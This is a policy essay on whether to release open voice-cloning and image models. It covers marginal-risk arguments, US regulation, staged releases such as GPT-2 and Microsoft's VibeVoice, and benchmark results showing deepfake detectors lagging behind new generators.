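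NTIA was less sure about political deepfakes. It wrote that open models had introduced some marginal risk to elections but might not make matters substantially worse, because people could already make deepfakes with closed models. In January 2024, someone used a closed voice-cloning service to make robocalls in which a fake President Biden discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire. The agency found that experts disagreed about the risk of disinformation, since distributing false stories may be harder than writing them. The report advised the government to monitor open models but not to restrict them for the time being.

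The report was mainly about models with at least 10 billion parameters, yet NTIA noted that most open models capable of political deepfakes were smaller. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which people had used to make abusive images, has 860 million parameters, about as many as ZONOS3-Mini. Bommasani and colleagues had already objected that licensing only the models that need a lot of computing power to train would miss the image models used in the documented abuse.

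The Trump administration has been more favourable to open models. Its AI Action Plan stressed their importance, as the law firm O'Melveny notes. President Trump rejected "overly burdensome regulation" in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He signed the order on 2 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order led to a voluntary scheme for government review of advanced models before release.

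That scheme covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and a clause says it should not be read as restricting open models after their release. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials told AI companies on 4 August they were considering extending it to open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) explains that restrictions on Chinese models were a matter for separate negotiations. Those talks could affect voice cloning, because the Chinese company Alibaba develops the open Qwen models.

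The government had still not published the scheme by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers as an open question. In late September the administration had announced another executive order and an agreement with industry, and the vice president had praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Companies seem to consider the matter unsettled, since on 2 December the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers to preserve access to open models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

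The exemption in the review scheme is broader than the marginal-risk argument justifies. It covers all open models, however much risk each one adds, while Kapoor and colleagues would examine each kind of misuse separately. It also gives a voice developer little guidance on impersonation, because the scheme concerns national security.

### What would be lost by withholding models

The case for release also depends on what people can do with open models. Besides their privacy and research benefits, these models let small companies build products without training their own. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 cloud prices. Developers can also adapt an open model to languages or trades that its maker neglected. If they adapt it in different ways, a fault in one product is less likely to appear in all the others.

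Openness can help detection. Bommasani and colleagues say public research on watermarks needs open models, because outsiders have to change how a model generates content and then test the result. They also found that the major open developers scored on average 20 percentage points higher than closed ones on a transparency index.

The value of these benefits is uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues cite a European Commission study which found that investing about €1 billion in open-source software added €65 billion to €95 billion to the European economy. But models differ from ordinary software, and many developers publish the weights without the training data that some research requires. Kapoor and colleagues admit that the economic benefits of open models are largely undocumented. This weakens the demand that critics measure the added harm before anyone withholds a model, since supporters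 have not measured most of the benefits either.

Kapoor and colleagues are more cautious than some people who use their framework. They write that it cannot settle a release decision by itself, because it does not weigh risks against benefits or cover unforeseen misuse. The rule "release unless the model adds measurable harm" is therefore an additional policy choice about who should bear the burden of proof.

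### Controls at banks, phone networks and platforms

Bommasani and colleagues argue that some controls work better downstream, at a point every attacker has to pass whichever model they use. For disinformation, that point is the platform that spreads the content, and for fraudulent emails it is often the email filter or the browser that blocks malicious software.

To counter voice fraud, phone networks can block calls that display a false number, and banks can delay unusual transfers or call customers back on a number already on file. These measures work whether the voice comes from an open model, a closed service or a human mimic, and the bank doesn't have to know which. They would also work against fraud that uses models criminals have already downloaded, which no new release rule can stop.

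Bommasani and colleagues are sceptical of laws that require developers to make generated content traceable, because a watermark may not survive when users modify an open model. They think marking genuine content may work better, since it requires cooperation only from honest people, such as a news agency that signs its photographs.

Downstream controls have gaps, however. A bank's call-back does not protect a grandmother who hands cash to a courier, and social media companies cannot remove images that people share in encrypted chats. Relying on these controls may also be unfair, because developers get the credit for a release while banks, platforms and victims pay for the defences. The argument is strongest where a capable institution stands between the attacker and the victim and somebody has checked that its defences work.

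### How developers of open deepfake software see their responsibility

People who build open deepfake software were making similar arguments before Kapoor and colleagues published the framework. For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed eleven men who developed, moderated or used an open-source face-swapping program. The researchers chose the project because its leaders had publicly opposed non-consensual uses, so the interviewees may have thought about misuse more than most developers.

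Many deepfake developers said that deepfakes would spread with or without their project, because the original face-swapping code was already in circulation and anyone who could not get their program would use a competitor's. Some compared their software to Photoshop, or to paint, saying that nobody blames a paint manufacturer for an offensive picture. Others hoped that people would learn to distrust video as deepfakes became common and familiar.

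The leaders had discussed a filter against pornography and a watermark that would identify videos as fakes, but decided against such restrictions because any user could delete them. One leader feared that users would move to a copy of the project with no restrictions or ethical rules. Their licence also let anyone use the program for any purpose, which is a basic principle of free software. As Widder explains in Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022), the Open Source Initiative accepts that freedom for everyone includes freedom for evil people.

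The developers had more influence than they thought. One leader regretted having no control over users but had helped choose the licence that gave up that control. The project banned people who asked for help with pornographic deepfakes, and one participant believed that built-in restrictions would deter many others, who only wanted a finished video and could not rewrite the code. Pressure from platforms also affected the project, which published its ethical statement after Google had dropped it from search results and GitHub had put it behind a login page.

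Widder and colleagues point out that open code makes it easier to find faults and hold programmers responsible for them. But if someone uses a working program to humiliate a woman, there is no fault in the code to fix, and other developers may never learn of the misuse. The interviews cannot show how common these attitudes are, but they show how easily people can end a discussion by saying "someone else would supply it" before anyone has measured what the project adds.

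### Small additions, missing evidence and irreversible releases

Every developer can use that argument, and each may be right about their own model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares the result to a boiling frog, which fails to notice that the water is slowly getting hotter. Suppose each new voice model raises fraud losses by 5%, and regulators object only to a release that raises them by 10% or more. After 20 releases, losses are about 2.7 times their original level (1.05^20), although every release passed the test.

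The report's remedy is to decide in advance how much total risk is tolerable and compare each release with that limit. Defenders of the marginal approach can accept this and still measure what each model adds. They can also reply that society adapts, and that losses need not rise if banks improve their checks as quickly as voice models improve. But somebody has to track the total risk, and a developer who compares its model only with the latest competitor doesn't do that.

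The choice of baseline becomes more important as open models catch up with closed ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recounts that in August 2025, OpenAI found its open gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. The open model seems to add little risk compared with the closed one, but both might be too dangerous to publish if measured against a fixed limit. Two equally capable models can also carry different risks, because the provider of a closed model can refuse requests and suspend accounts. Kapoor and colleagues allow for this by including the safeguards of closed services in the comparison, but warn against assuming that those safeguards work.

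Another objection is that a lack of evidence does not show that the risk is low. Kapoor and colleagues agree, and add that a low marginal risk today would not prove that the risk will stay low. Yet a policy of releasing models until someone demonstrates harm allows release even when the risk is unknown. Evidence is hard to collect because developers cannot see how people use an open model, and victims rarely know which program produced the voice they heard. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, notes that most evaluations still do not compare open models systematically with existing tools.

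Supporters reply that hardly any new technology could be released if uncertainty were enough to block it. A developer can reduce the uncertainty fairly cheaply before publishing. Researchers could give two groups of volunteers the same impersonation task, one using the new model and the other using the best existing one, then compare how many listeners each group deceives and how long the work takes. The comparison would show whether the new model lets people do anything they couldn't do before, though it would not predict losses from fraud.

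The third objection is that a developer can publish a withheld model later but cannot take back a mistaken release. This is a good reason to demand stronger evidence for a model with new abilities than for a near copy of one already public, since withholding the copy would not take the original out of circulation. Delay still has drawbacks, because patients, researchers and small companies must do without the model in the meantime.

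Permanence also means that a comparison made on release day can go out of date. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model whose abilities make misuse more practical if users can get past its safeguards. The framework recommends new tests whenever a developer materially changes a model, its tools or the way it is released. But the first version stays in circulation, so the first assessment has to cover both what the model does as downloaded and what users could plausibly turn it into.

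## The view that release should come in stages

A developer who cannot tell how much harm a model will add can release it in stages, rather than deciding at once whether to publish it or withhold it for good. The developer can then look for misuse while the most worrying part of the model is still private. This requires neither a reliable detector nor proof that the marginal risk is low. But the early stages have to provide evidence about the later ones, and somebody has to use the time between stages.

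### What to release, when and to whom

Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, did not recommend a particular policy. They wanted researchers to stop treating release as a yes-or-no decision, and divided it into three choices:

- What to release. It could be a program anyone can run, source code, a trained model, training data, or only a paper describing the method.
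- When to release it. A developer could publish at once, on a fixed date, after a review every couple of months, or when someone else publishes the same technology. They could also publish more powerful versions in turn.
- Who gets it. The developer could admit everyone, judge applicants one by one, accept people whom an auditor has approved, or share only within a trusted group of laboratories.

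These choices matter because a new technique leads to widespread crime only if criminals hear of it, turn it into a working tool and find it profitable. Voice cloning is easy to adopt, since a gang that already runs telephone scams can add a cloned voice without changing anything else. A finished program helps criminals with no technical skill, who could not rebuild the system from a paper.

Ovadya and Whittlestone's example of successful restraint is Face2Face, which changes a person's expressions in a video in real time. Its inventors kept the code private, and three years later nobody had turned the technique into an easy-to-use product. But access rarely shrinks once a tool is easy to use and profitable, a pattern Ovadya and Whittlestone call the "access ratchet".

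They list detectability as one of four partial safeguards, along with watermarks, consent from the person imitated and a central record of every alteration. Their standard for detectability is only that developers should not deliberately try to defeat detectors. A developer could meet it and still release a model whose output no detector recognises.

Solaiman, who had worked on the release of GPT-2 at OpenAI, later included staged release in a scale of six access levels. The levels are fully closed, staged release, access through a hosted page, access through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. As a system moves toward fully open, outsiders can examine more of it and the developer has less control over it. Staged release fits awkwardly as a single level because it is a way of moving between the others. OpenAI, for example, first offered its image generator DALL·E 2 on a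 hosted page and added a programming interface seven months later.

A developer can reverse any of these steps except the ones that give people the weights. A developer can also lose control of the timing. In 2022 Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion by hosting the model itself, and someone leaked the weights 12 days later. Solaiman estimates that serious research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

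### GPT-2 and its four steps

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications", such as fake news and automated abuse. In *Better Language Models*, the company called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the steps that followed.

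| 2019 | Parameters of the model released | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A first report and a template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

Between stages, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had organised disinformation or hate campaigns. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, but no working tools. The people discussing it seemed to know little about machine learning, and most had lost interest by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this monitoring could not reveal what governments or skilled criminal groups were doing.

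Four outside institutions studied the larger GPT-2 models before their release. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of generated news stories out of ten, and the average rose from 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model to 6.72 for the next size and 6.91 for the largest. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the small final gain made the company more willing to publish the full model. But when researchers at a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing, the model produced consistent propaganda that an existing detector usually missed.

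The detector OpenAI published in November used RoBERTa, a language model that does not generate text. It was about 95% accurate on a test with equal numbers of web pages and GPT-2 texts. It did worse on short passages, and its accuracy depended heavily on the method used to sample words from GPT-2. With unrestricted sampling, the simple detector from May had reached 88% on the smallest model but only 74% on the largest. In another test, accuracy fell to 76% after researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews.

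OpenAI knew that 95% accuracy was not enough. In August, its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* had estimated that a detector in regular use would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 articles are machine-written, and a detector is equally accurate on machine-written and genuine articles. At 95% accuracy, it catches 95 of the 100 but also flags 495 genuine articles, while at 99.9% it misses almost none and flags about ten genuine articles. In November, the company wrote that its detector was too inaccurate to use alone, but it still released the full model.

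Later detection results were worse. Mozilla Foundation's *Who wrote that?* quotes a report that OpenAI's next text detector, from January 2023, recognised only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. OpenAI withdrew the detector in July 2023.

More developers should follow OpenAI's example with GPT-2 and publish samples of a model's output before releasing the model. Solaiman and colleagues found that detectors trained on a large model's texts also worked on smaller models, but detectors trained on a small model's texts did worse on larger ones. Outsiders who had only the 124-million-parameter model were therefore poorly equipped to prepare for the full one. OpenAI published samples from all four sizes in May, which gave outsiders six months to train detectors on the largest model's output before anyone could download that model.

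Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and found that it could recognise text from Grover models 92% of the time. They argued that releasing such generators would help defenders. In OpenAI's tests, however, RoBERTa detected GPT-2's text better than a GPT-2 model of equal size did. If that holds for other generators, defenders can do much of their work with samples of a generator's text, without the generator itself.

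OpenAI said it had seen "minimal evidence of planned misuse" and many good applications, which gave it the confidence to finish releasing GPT-2. The delay may have given people time to adapt, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, in which case an immediate release would have gone just as well. Without a comparison case, it is impossible to tell which explanation is right.

### VibeVoice, released first and restricted later

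Microsoft reversed the order with its voice model VibeVoice. On 25 August 2025 it published a system that could generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four people, imitating voices from samples. The model was very good for its time. Peng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *VibeVoice Technical Report*, asked 24 listeners to rate long conversations for realism, expressiveness and overall preference. On a five-point scale, the larger version, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 3.76, compared with 3.66 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro preview and 3.40 for ElevenLabs v3 alpha. The lead over Google was small compared with the variation between ratings, and Google's model used its own default voices because it could not copy a sample. The listeners also did not have to decide whether a voice belonged to someone they knew.

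Microsoft tried to reduce the risk. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Unveils VibeVoice for Longer Conversational AI Audio* reported at the launch that each recording would contain a hidden watermark and a spoken disclaimer, such as "This segment was generated by AI". The terms limited the model to research and banned impersonation, disinformation and live voice conversion during calls. But a fraudster can ignore the terms and cut out the disclaimer with any audio editor.

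According to the timeline in Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), the company removed the code on 5 September, after eleven days, because it had discovered that people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". The notice did not describe those uses or how Microsoft found them, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the watermark helped. The main purpose of watching an early release is to learn from it, but other developers of voice models learned almost nothing from this one.

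Microsoft at first promised on its project page, also titled *VibeVoice* (2025), to keep the code offline until it was confident that such misuse was no longer possible. No developer could meet that standard with an open model, because users can alter whatever they download.

Microsoft withdrew VibeVoice too late to remove it from circulation. People had already saved the files, and at least one copy of the code was back online the day Microsoft took the original down. Microsoft disabled its download of the larger model, but the weights of the smaller one, *VibeVoice-1.5B*, were still on its account in 2026.

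On 3 December 2025 Microsoft released VibeVoice-Realtime, a model with 0.5 billion parameters and a fixed set of voices. The company supplied the voices as ready-made embeddings and withheld the component that creates new embeddings from recordings. Anyone who wanted another voice had to ask the team. Microsoft kept the disclaimer and watermark, and later that month added experimental voices in nine more languages.

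Holding back a component may be weaker protection than it seems. *Extracting Voice Styles from Frozen TTS Models via Gradient-Based Inverse Optimization* (2026) reports that withholding a similar part of another released speech generator "removed a convenience but not the capability". The restriction can still stop people who only know how to run a finished program, which Ovadya and Whittlestone would count as progress.

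Starting with the December model would have kept Microsoft's best version private for longer, but it might not have avoided the trouble. With voice cloning, the dangerous step is adding a feature, and a model with fixed voices reveals little about how people will misuse that feature. Experience with GPT-2's smaller versions was more informative because they did roughly what the full version did, only less well.

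A model's size is also a poor guide to how easily it can be misused. Concordia AI and Z.AI's *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that the largest open models need so much computing power and expertise that mainly well-resourced actors can misuse them. This barrier does not exist for a voice model that runs on a phone, like ZONOS3-Mini.

A hosted trial of cloning would be more informative, because the developer could see what users ask for. But criminals may avoid a service that logs their requests, so a trial with few attempts at fraud would be weak evidence that publishing the weights is safe. Many attempts would be a much clearer warning.

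### Voice models that developers kept back

Microsoft had been more cautious with an earlier line of voice models. In 2023 it presented VALL-E, which copies a voice from a short sample. *RVCBench* (2026), a comparison of voice-cloning systems, still lists VALL-E as not open. VALL-E 2 followed in 2024, and the OECD's *Microsoft's VALL-E 2 AI Voice Cloning Raises Security Concerns* (2024) records that it was not publicly available and that Microsoft and security experts had warned of voice spoofing and fraud. About a year later Microsoft published VibeVoice, so its earlier caution did not amount to a lasting policy on voice cloning.

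In March 2024, OpenAI announced Voice Engine, which it said could copy a speaker's voice from a 15-second sample. The company gave access only to a small group of partners, citing the potential for misuse, particularly in an election year. The partners had to obtain the speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and OpenAI watermarked the audio. A year later the tool was still a limited preview. OpenAI also urged banks to stop using voices to authenticate customers, a precaution they could take before such tools became common.

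Microsoft also offers voice cloning as a closed service. Neowin's *Microsoft's new AI voice model could be a deepfake game changer* reports that anyone can test its "personal voice" feature, but businesses must apply for full access. Users must get the speaker's explicit consent. Microsoft adds a watermark automatically and says it can detect the mark with 99.7% accuracy across various kinds of audio editing. VibeVoice also carried a watermark, but personal voice's watermark is added on computers that Microsoft controls.

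Keeping the weights private does not guarantee good safeguards. *Alania-2* (2026) describes a Turkish voice-cloning service whose developers do not publish the model. For more elaborate clones, the customer must read a text live, and software checks that the voice matches. For instant clones, the service requires only a statement that the speaker has agreed. The developers label every response as AI-generated but admit that they do not yet watermark the audio.

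At the other extreme, some researchers publish the weights and leave safeguards to whoever uses them. The *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026) accompanies an open voice-cloning model and urges people to consider watermarks and consent checks before building it into a product. The *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (2026) puts more of the burden on the developer, with a similarly non-binding recommendation to consider including a watermark and an evaluated detector in any release.

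### When delay helps

A developer who withholds a model protects people only until someone else publishes an equivalent. After that, keeping the first one private mostly deprives honest users of it. The delay is also worth more if defenders prepare in the meantime.

Suppose an open voice model would add $200,000 a month to fraud losses, and banks could halve this with new checks that take six months to introduce. The table compares the added losses over the first year.

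| Decision | What happens | Added losses in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | Banks start work at once and finish after six months | $1.8 million |
| Wait six months | Banks prepare during the delay | $0.6 million |
| Wait six months | Banks start only when the model comes out | $1.2 million |
| Wait six months | Banks prepare from the start, but a rival publishes an equivalent after two months | $1.4 million |

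A delay still saves $600,000 if banks don't use it to strengthen their defences, but only because it pushes everything back six months, including the model's benefits to patients and businesses. It saves twice as much if banks do use it, because criminals never get a period of weak defences to exploit. In the last case, most of the intended protection disappears when the rival publishes.

The benefit of delaying a release shrinks once others publish an equivalent model, which took about six months in the case of GPT-2. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, and within six months more than five groups told the company that they had replicated it. In August, students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. OpenAI released its own full model in November, so the last three months of the delay protected little. By then others had published even larger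 language models, and OpenAI acknowledged that it was continuing mainly to provide a test case of a complete staged release.

The gap may be similar for voice models. *RVCBench* dates the closed VALL-E to 2023 and XTTS, an open model that clones voices in 16 languages, to 2024. The listing does not show that XTTS was as good as VALL-E, but XTTS let people clone a voice from a short sample without VALL-E. For AI models in general, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year.

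Developers can rarely predict when others will match their model. Before announcing GPT-2, OpenAI did not know how soon other laboratories would publish something similar, and afterwards it had trouble finding out how their work was going. Withholding a model can even shorten the wait for an equivalent by challenging others to reproduce it, as the Brown students did. A developer could sensibly use the event-based timing that Ovadya and Whittlestone describe, keeping the model private but reconsidering as soon as someone publishes an equivalent. Researchers who find software flaws often set a fixed deadline for disclosure instead, but unlike model developers, they know who has to write the fix.

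The developer of a voice model could prepare by warning banks that still identify customers by voice and giving sample recordings to people who build detectors. It would also help to decide beforehand what would stop the next step. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that developers should tie open releases to "concrete, testable safety criteria" and postpone them when a model fails. OpenAI said in August 2019 that misuse or a partner's findings could change its plans, but it set no threshold. A voice developer could commit to stopping if detectors miss more than a stated share of its model's cloned voices over a telephone line, or if investigators confirm a certain number of scams during a hosted trial.

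### Hype, gatekeepers and unequal access

Critics suspect that a company may call its model too dangerous to release because this makes the model sound impressive. MIT Technology Review's *An AI for generating fake news could also help detect it* (2019) described OpenAI as having withheld GPT-2 "rather dramatically". The publicity had a drawback even if OpenAI was sincere. Solaiman and colleagues thought that press coverage had prompted much of the talk about misuse they saw on forums. Ovadya and Whittlestone had warned that publicity could do this and could alarm the public needlessly, but they noted that some public concern may be necessary before telephone companies and platforms pay for defences. A developer can reduce the problem by briefing banks and detector builders privately and publishing test results instead of frightening demonstrations.

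Staged release also gives a private company power over who may study its model and what they may publish. The contract OpenAI offered its GPT-2 partners required them to submit any paper to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher, and they could not publish without written approval. OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds, but it decided what qualified as a safety ground.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral third party choose who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results. The third party would help most if it could also see the developer's evidence of misuse, which Microsoft did not share in the case of VibeVoice. There is some experience of outside review in research on dangerous biology, though the institutions there are very different.

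Early access tends to go to people the developer already knows or can easily check. All four of OpenAI's partners were American institutions, and each agreement took extensive negotiation. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe researchers vetting strangers through hurried internet searches. Someone building a detector in Lagos or a small bank in Peru could easily miss out, even though criminals may target people there too.

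Solaiman and colleagues proposed vetting applicants once for access to several models, much as genetics researchers share sensitive data. That would be fairer and cheaper, but each additional person with the weights makes a leak more likely. Developers can avoid much of this conflict between access and security by keeping the weights on their own servers during the early stages and giving defenders recordings, which are enough to train and test a detector.

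## Whether detectors fall behind new generators, and whether openness is the cause

Giving detector developers early samples is worthwhile only if detectors can keep up with new generators. Many researchers think they can't, and tests on images, video and speech partly support this view. Even if detectors do fall behind, openness may not be the cause, since a closed generator can be equally new to a detector.

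### Twenty detectors and ten image generators

Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication*, tested twenty image detectors on pictures from ten generators released between December 2022 and May 2026. For each generator, they tested every detector on 100 genuine and 100 generated pictures. They cropped all the pictures to the same size, so that detectors could not use the dimensions as a clue, and ran each detector as its makers published it. They report that the best accuracy among the detectors fell from 99.5% on the 2022 generator to 76% on generators from 2026.

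The detailed results don't show such a steady decline. The table gives the percentage accuracy of five of the detectors and the average for all twenty.

| Detector | Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2022, open) | FLUX.2 (2025, open) | FLUX.2 with an add-on (2025, open) | HiDream-O1 (2026, open) | GPT Image-2 (2026, closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROBE | 99.5 | 55.5 | 51.0 | 56.5 | 54.0 |
| OmniAID | 98.0 | 72.0 | 57.5 | 90.5 | 50.5 |
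| SICA | 95.5 | 95.0 | 70.5 | 98.0 | 70.0 |
| D3 | 81.0 | 93.0 | 76.0 | 91.5 | 84.0 |
| FerretNet | 50.5 | 87.0 | 98.5 | 98.0 | 99.5 |
| Average of all twenty | 63.3 | 68.9 | 62.3 | 70.1 | 65.8 |

The 76% is D3's lowest score on any of the ten generators, and it came on a modified version of FLUX.2 from 2025. Every other detector scored below 76% on at least one generator, so 76% is the best accuracy that any single detector maintained across all ten. On the two generators from 2026, FerretNet scored 98% and 99.5%, and the average detector did slightly better than on the 2022 generator.

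FerretNet failed in a second test by Hashmi and colleagues, however, detecting only 40 of 1,000 pictures made by six generators from 2022 to 2024. Seven of the twenty detectors labelled almost every picture in that test as real, catching at most 5.5% of the fakes and accepting at least 96% of the genuine pictures.

The main problem in these results is that nobody can predict which detector will work. For each of the ten generators, at least one detector scored 95% or more, but it was not always the same one. A journalist with a picture of unknown origin would not know which detector to trust when PROBE and FerretNet disagree.

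Detectors also do badly against people who try to fool them. When the researchers made small changes to the pictures, tailored to each detector, all twenty fell below 2% accuracy. The researchers had full access to the detectors, so this weakness has more to do with the openness of the detectors than of the generators.

### A test that vouches for real pictures

Hashmi and colleagues propose asking a narrower question: could a known generator have produced this picture? Their test has four steps:

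1. Take a caption that describes the picture, which another program can write.
2. Run an open generator in reverse, from the picture back to the random noise that could have produced it.
3. Run the generator forwards again from that noise and compare the copy with the original. The comparison covers pixels, structure, visual impression and meaning, and gives a score between 0 and 1 that is low when the copy is faithful.
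4. Repeat this for every generator on a list. If the score is above a set threshold each time, certify the picture as authentic relative to those generators. Otherwise, give no verdict and show the faithful copy as evidence.

The test works because generators tend to reproduce generated pictures more faithfully than photographs. For each generator, the researchers scored pictures known to be generated and set a threshold that would certify at most 1% of them as real. They call a wrongly certified fake a false positive, whereas an ordinary detector's false positive is a genuine item flagged as fake. A new generator requires a new threshold but no retraining.

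Hashmi and colleagues then applied the test to 3,000 pictures from Reddit. Of these, 1,116 passed at the threshold for the 2022 generator, but only 55 to 79 passed at the thresholds for generators from 2024. They conclude that every new generator reduces the number of pictures that anyone can still authenticate.

The Reddit figures are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they seem, though it is plausible. The researchers scored the pictures once, using Stable Diffusion 3, and applied five thresholds to those scores. The figures show that newer generators require a stricter threshold, but not that the 2022 generator failed to copy 1,116 pictures, because the researchers never ran the Reddit pictures through it. No one established how many of the 3,000 pictures were genuine either, and one group of search terms was about AI art.

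The test cannot prove that a picture is fake, since a generator may also copy a simple photograph well. A certificate does not rule out generators missing from the list. All closed generators are missing, because outsiders cannot run them in reverse. The test is also unreliable for pictures that combine real and generated parts, and the researchers have not extended it to sound. Checking one picture against one generator takes about 12 seconds on one graphics card. A court could use the test on an important photograph, but if it can certify fewer than 3% of ordinary pictures, the result will usually be inconclusive.

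### Fakes from social media

Laboratory tests use pictures that researchers made for the purpose, whereas *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses items that people flagged as suspicious in 2024, on social media or on TrueMedia.org, a free checking service used mainly by journalists. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages. Seven analysts labelled each item by tracing its source and looking for signs of AI, and excluded items they could not classify.

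The researchers tested three open-source detectors for each medium. They report that AUC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, compared with results on the tests the detectors' makers had used. These are relative falls, so a 50% drop from a perfect AUC of 1 leaves a detector at 0.5, no better than chance. The scores they list for the three video detectors imply a smaller fall of about 41%. The AUC of AASIST, a widely used speech detector, fell from 1.00 to 0.43.

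Part of the drop comes from how the items were chosen. People submitted recordings and pictures that they could not judge themselves, so the collection is harder to classify than typical social media posts. But these are also the items for which people most need a detector.

Commercial detectors did better, and the best reached 78% accuracy for video, 89% for audio and 82% for images. The audio figure may be too high, because the analysts relied partly on commercial detectors when they labelled some recordings as fake. Chandra and colleagues estimate from disagreements among the labellers that detectors should be able to reach at least 90% accuracy.

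Outdated training data explains much of the failure. When the researchers trained the open-source detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest, AASIST's AUC rose from 0.43 to 0.91. The image detectors hardly improved, which the researchers attributed to a shortage of training images.

That explanation was incomplete. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) retested one of the image methods, which had ended up calling every picture fake and scored 63%. The researchers used the same small training set, but adjusted the whole network instead of only its last layer and tuned the learning rate more carefully. Accuracy rose to 81%, almost equal to the best commercial detector's. Always answering "fake" would have scored 61% on these pictures, so the method went from nearly useless to moderately good.

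*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that by July 2026 a continually updated detector had reached 86.9% on the same images, averaged over real and fake ones. Detectors can evidently catch up with the fakes of 2024 after about two years, but someone who receives a fake needs a detector that works that week.

### Why old detectors miss new pictures

*How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detection methods on pictures from 291 generators. It tested the detectors without retraining them or adjusting their thresholds, because most users do neither. Average accuracy fell from about 79% on generators from 2020 and 2021 to about 38% on those from 2024. A score that far below 50% suggests the detectors called most of the newer fakes real.

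This looks like the steady decline that is missing from Hashmi and colleagues' results. The results probably differ because Hashmi and colleagues included many detectors from 2025 and 2026, while Ren and colleagues tested more of the older ones. Both fit the idea that a detector recognises the kinds of pictures it learned from.

Ren and colleagues found more direct evidence for this by comparing versions of a detector called AIDE that had the same design but different training images. On one collection of recent fakes, the versions differed by about 50 percentage points. The ranking of detectors also changed greatly between collections, although a few detectors remained nearly perfect on some recent generators.

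Recent training does not always let detectors keep up with new generators. In November 2026, *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* compared twelve detectors, some of them retrained, on 33 generators. B-Free scored 98.9% on an early version of Stable Diffusion but 72.1% on GPT Image-2. None of the twelve scored above 77% on GPT Image-2, too low a score to justify accusing anyone of faking a picture.

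### Cloned speech on clean recordings and on the telephone

The best results for cloned speech are far better. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) describes the October 2026 results of a leaderboard run by Podonos. The test has 4,524 short English clips, half genuine and half from about 25 speech generators, including the closed service ElevenLabs and the open models F5-TTS and Chatterbox. Podonos keeps the correct answers secret.

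Two detectors from the company Neural Defend made three errors each, an accuracy of 99.93%. Thirteen of the 28 systems reached at least 95%, up from two of eight in May. The best of the ten purely open-source detectors scored 70.5%, and the other nine scored between 47.6% and 62.9%, close to chance. Podonos explains in its *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark* that researchers trained many of these detectors on the standard academic data, which predate modern voice cloning.

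There is reason to treat the top scores with some caution. Selvarajan and colleagues work for Neural Defend, the winning company. Like most vendors on the list, it ran its detectors itself and sent Podonos the answers, and vendors see their results before deciding whether to publish them. The genuine clips also come from three well-known public collections, so a commercial detector may have been trained on the same speakers, or even the same recordings. A score on clean, familiar English speech is little evidence of how well a detector would work on a noisy phone call from a worried customer.

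Fraud often depends on telephone calls, and phone networks remove high and low frequencies and compress the rest. Podonos has released telephone versions of its clips, but by the end of October it had published no results for them.

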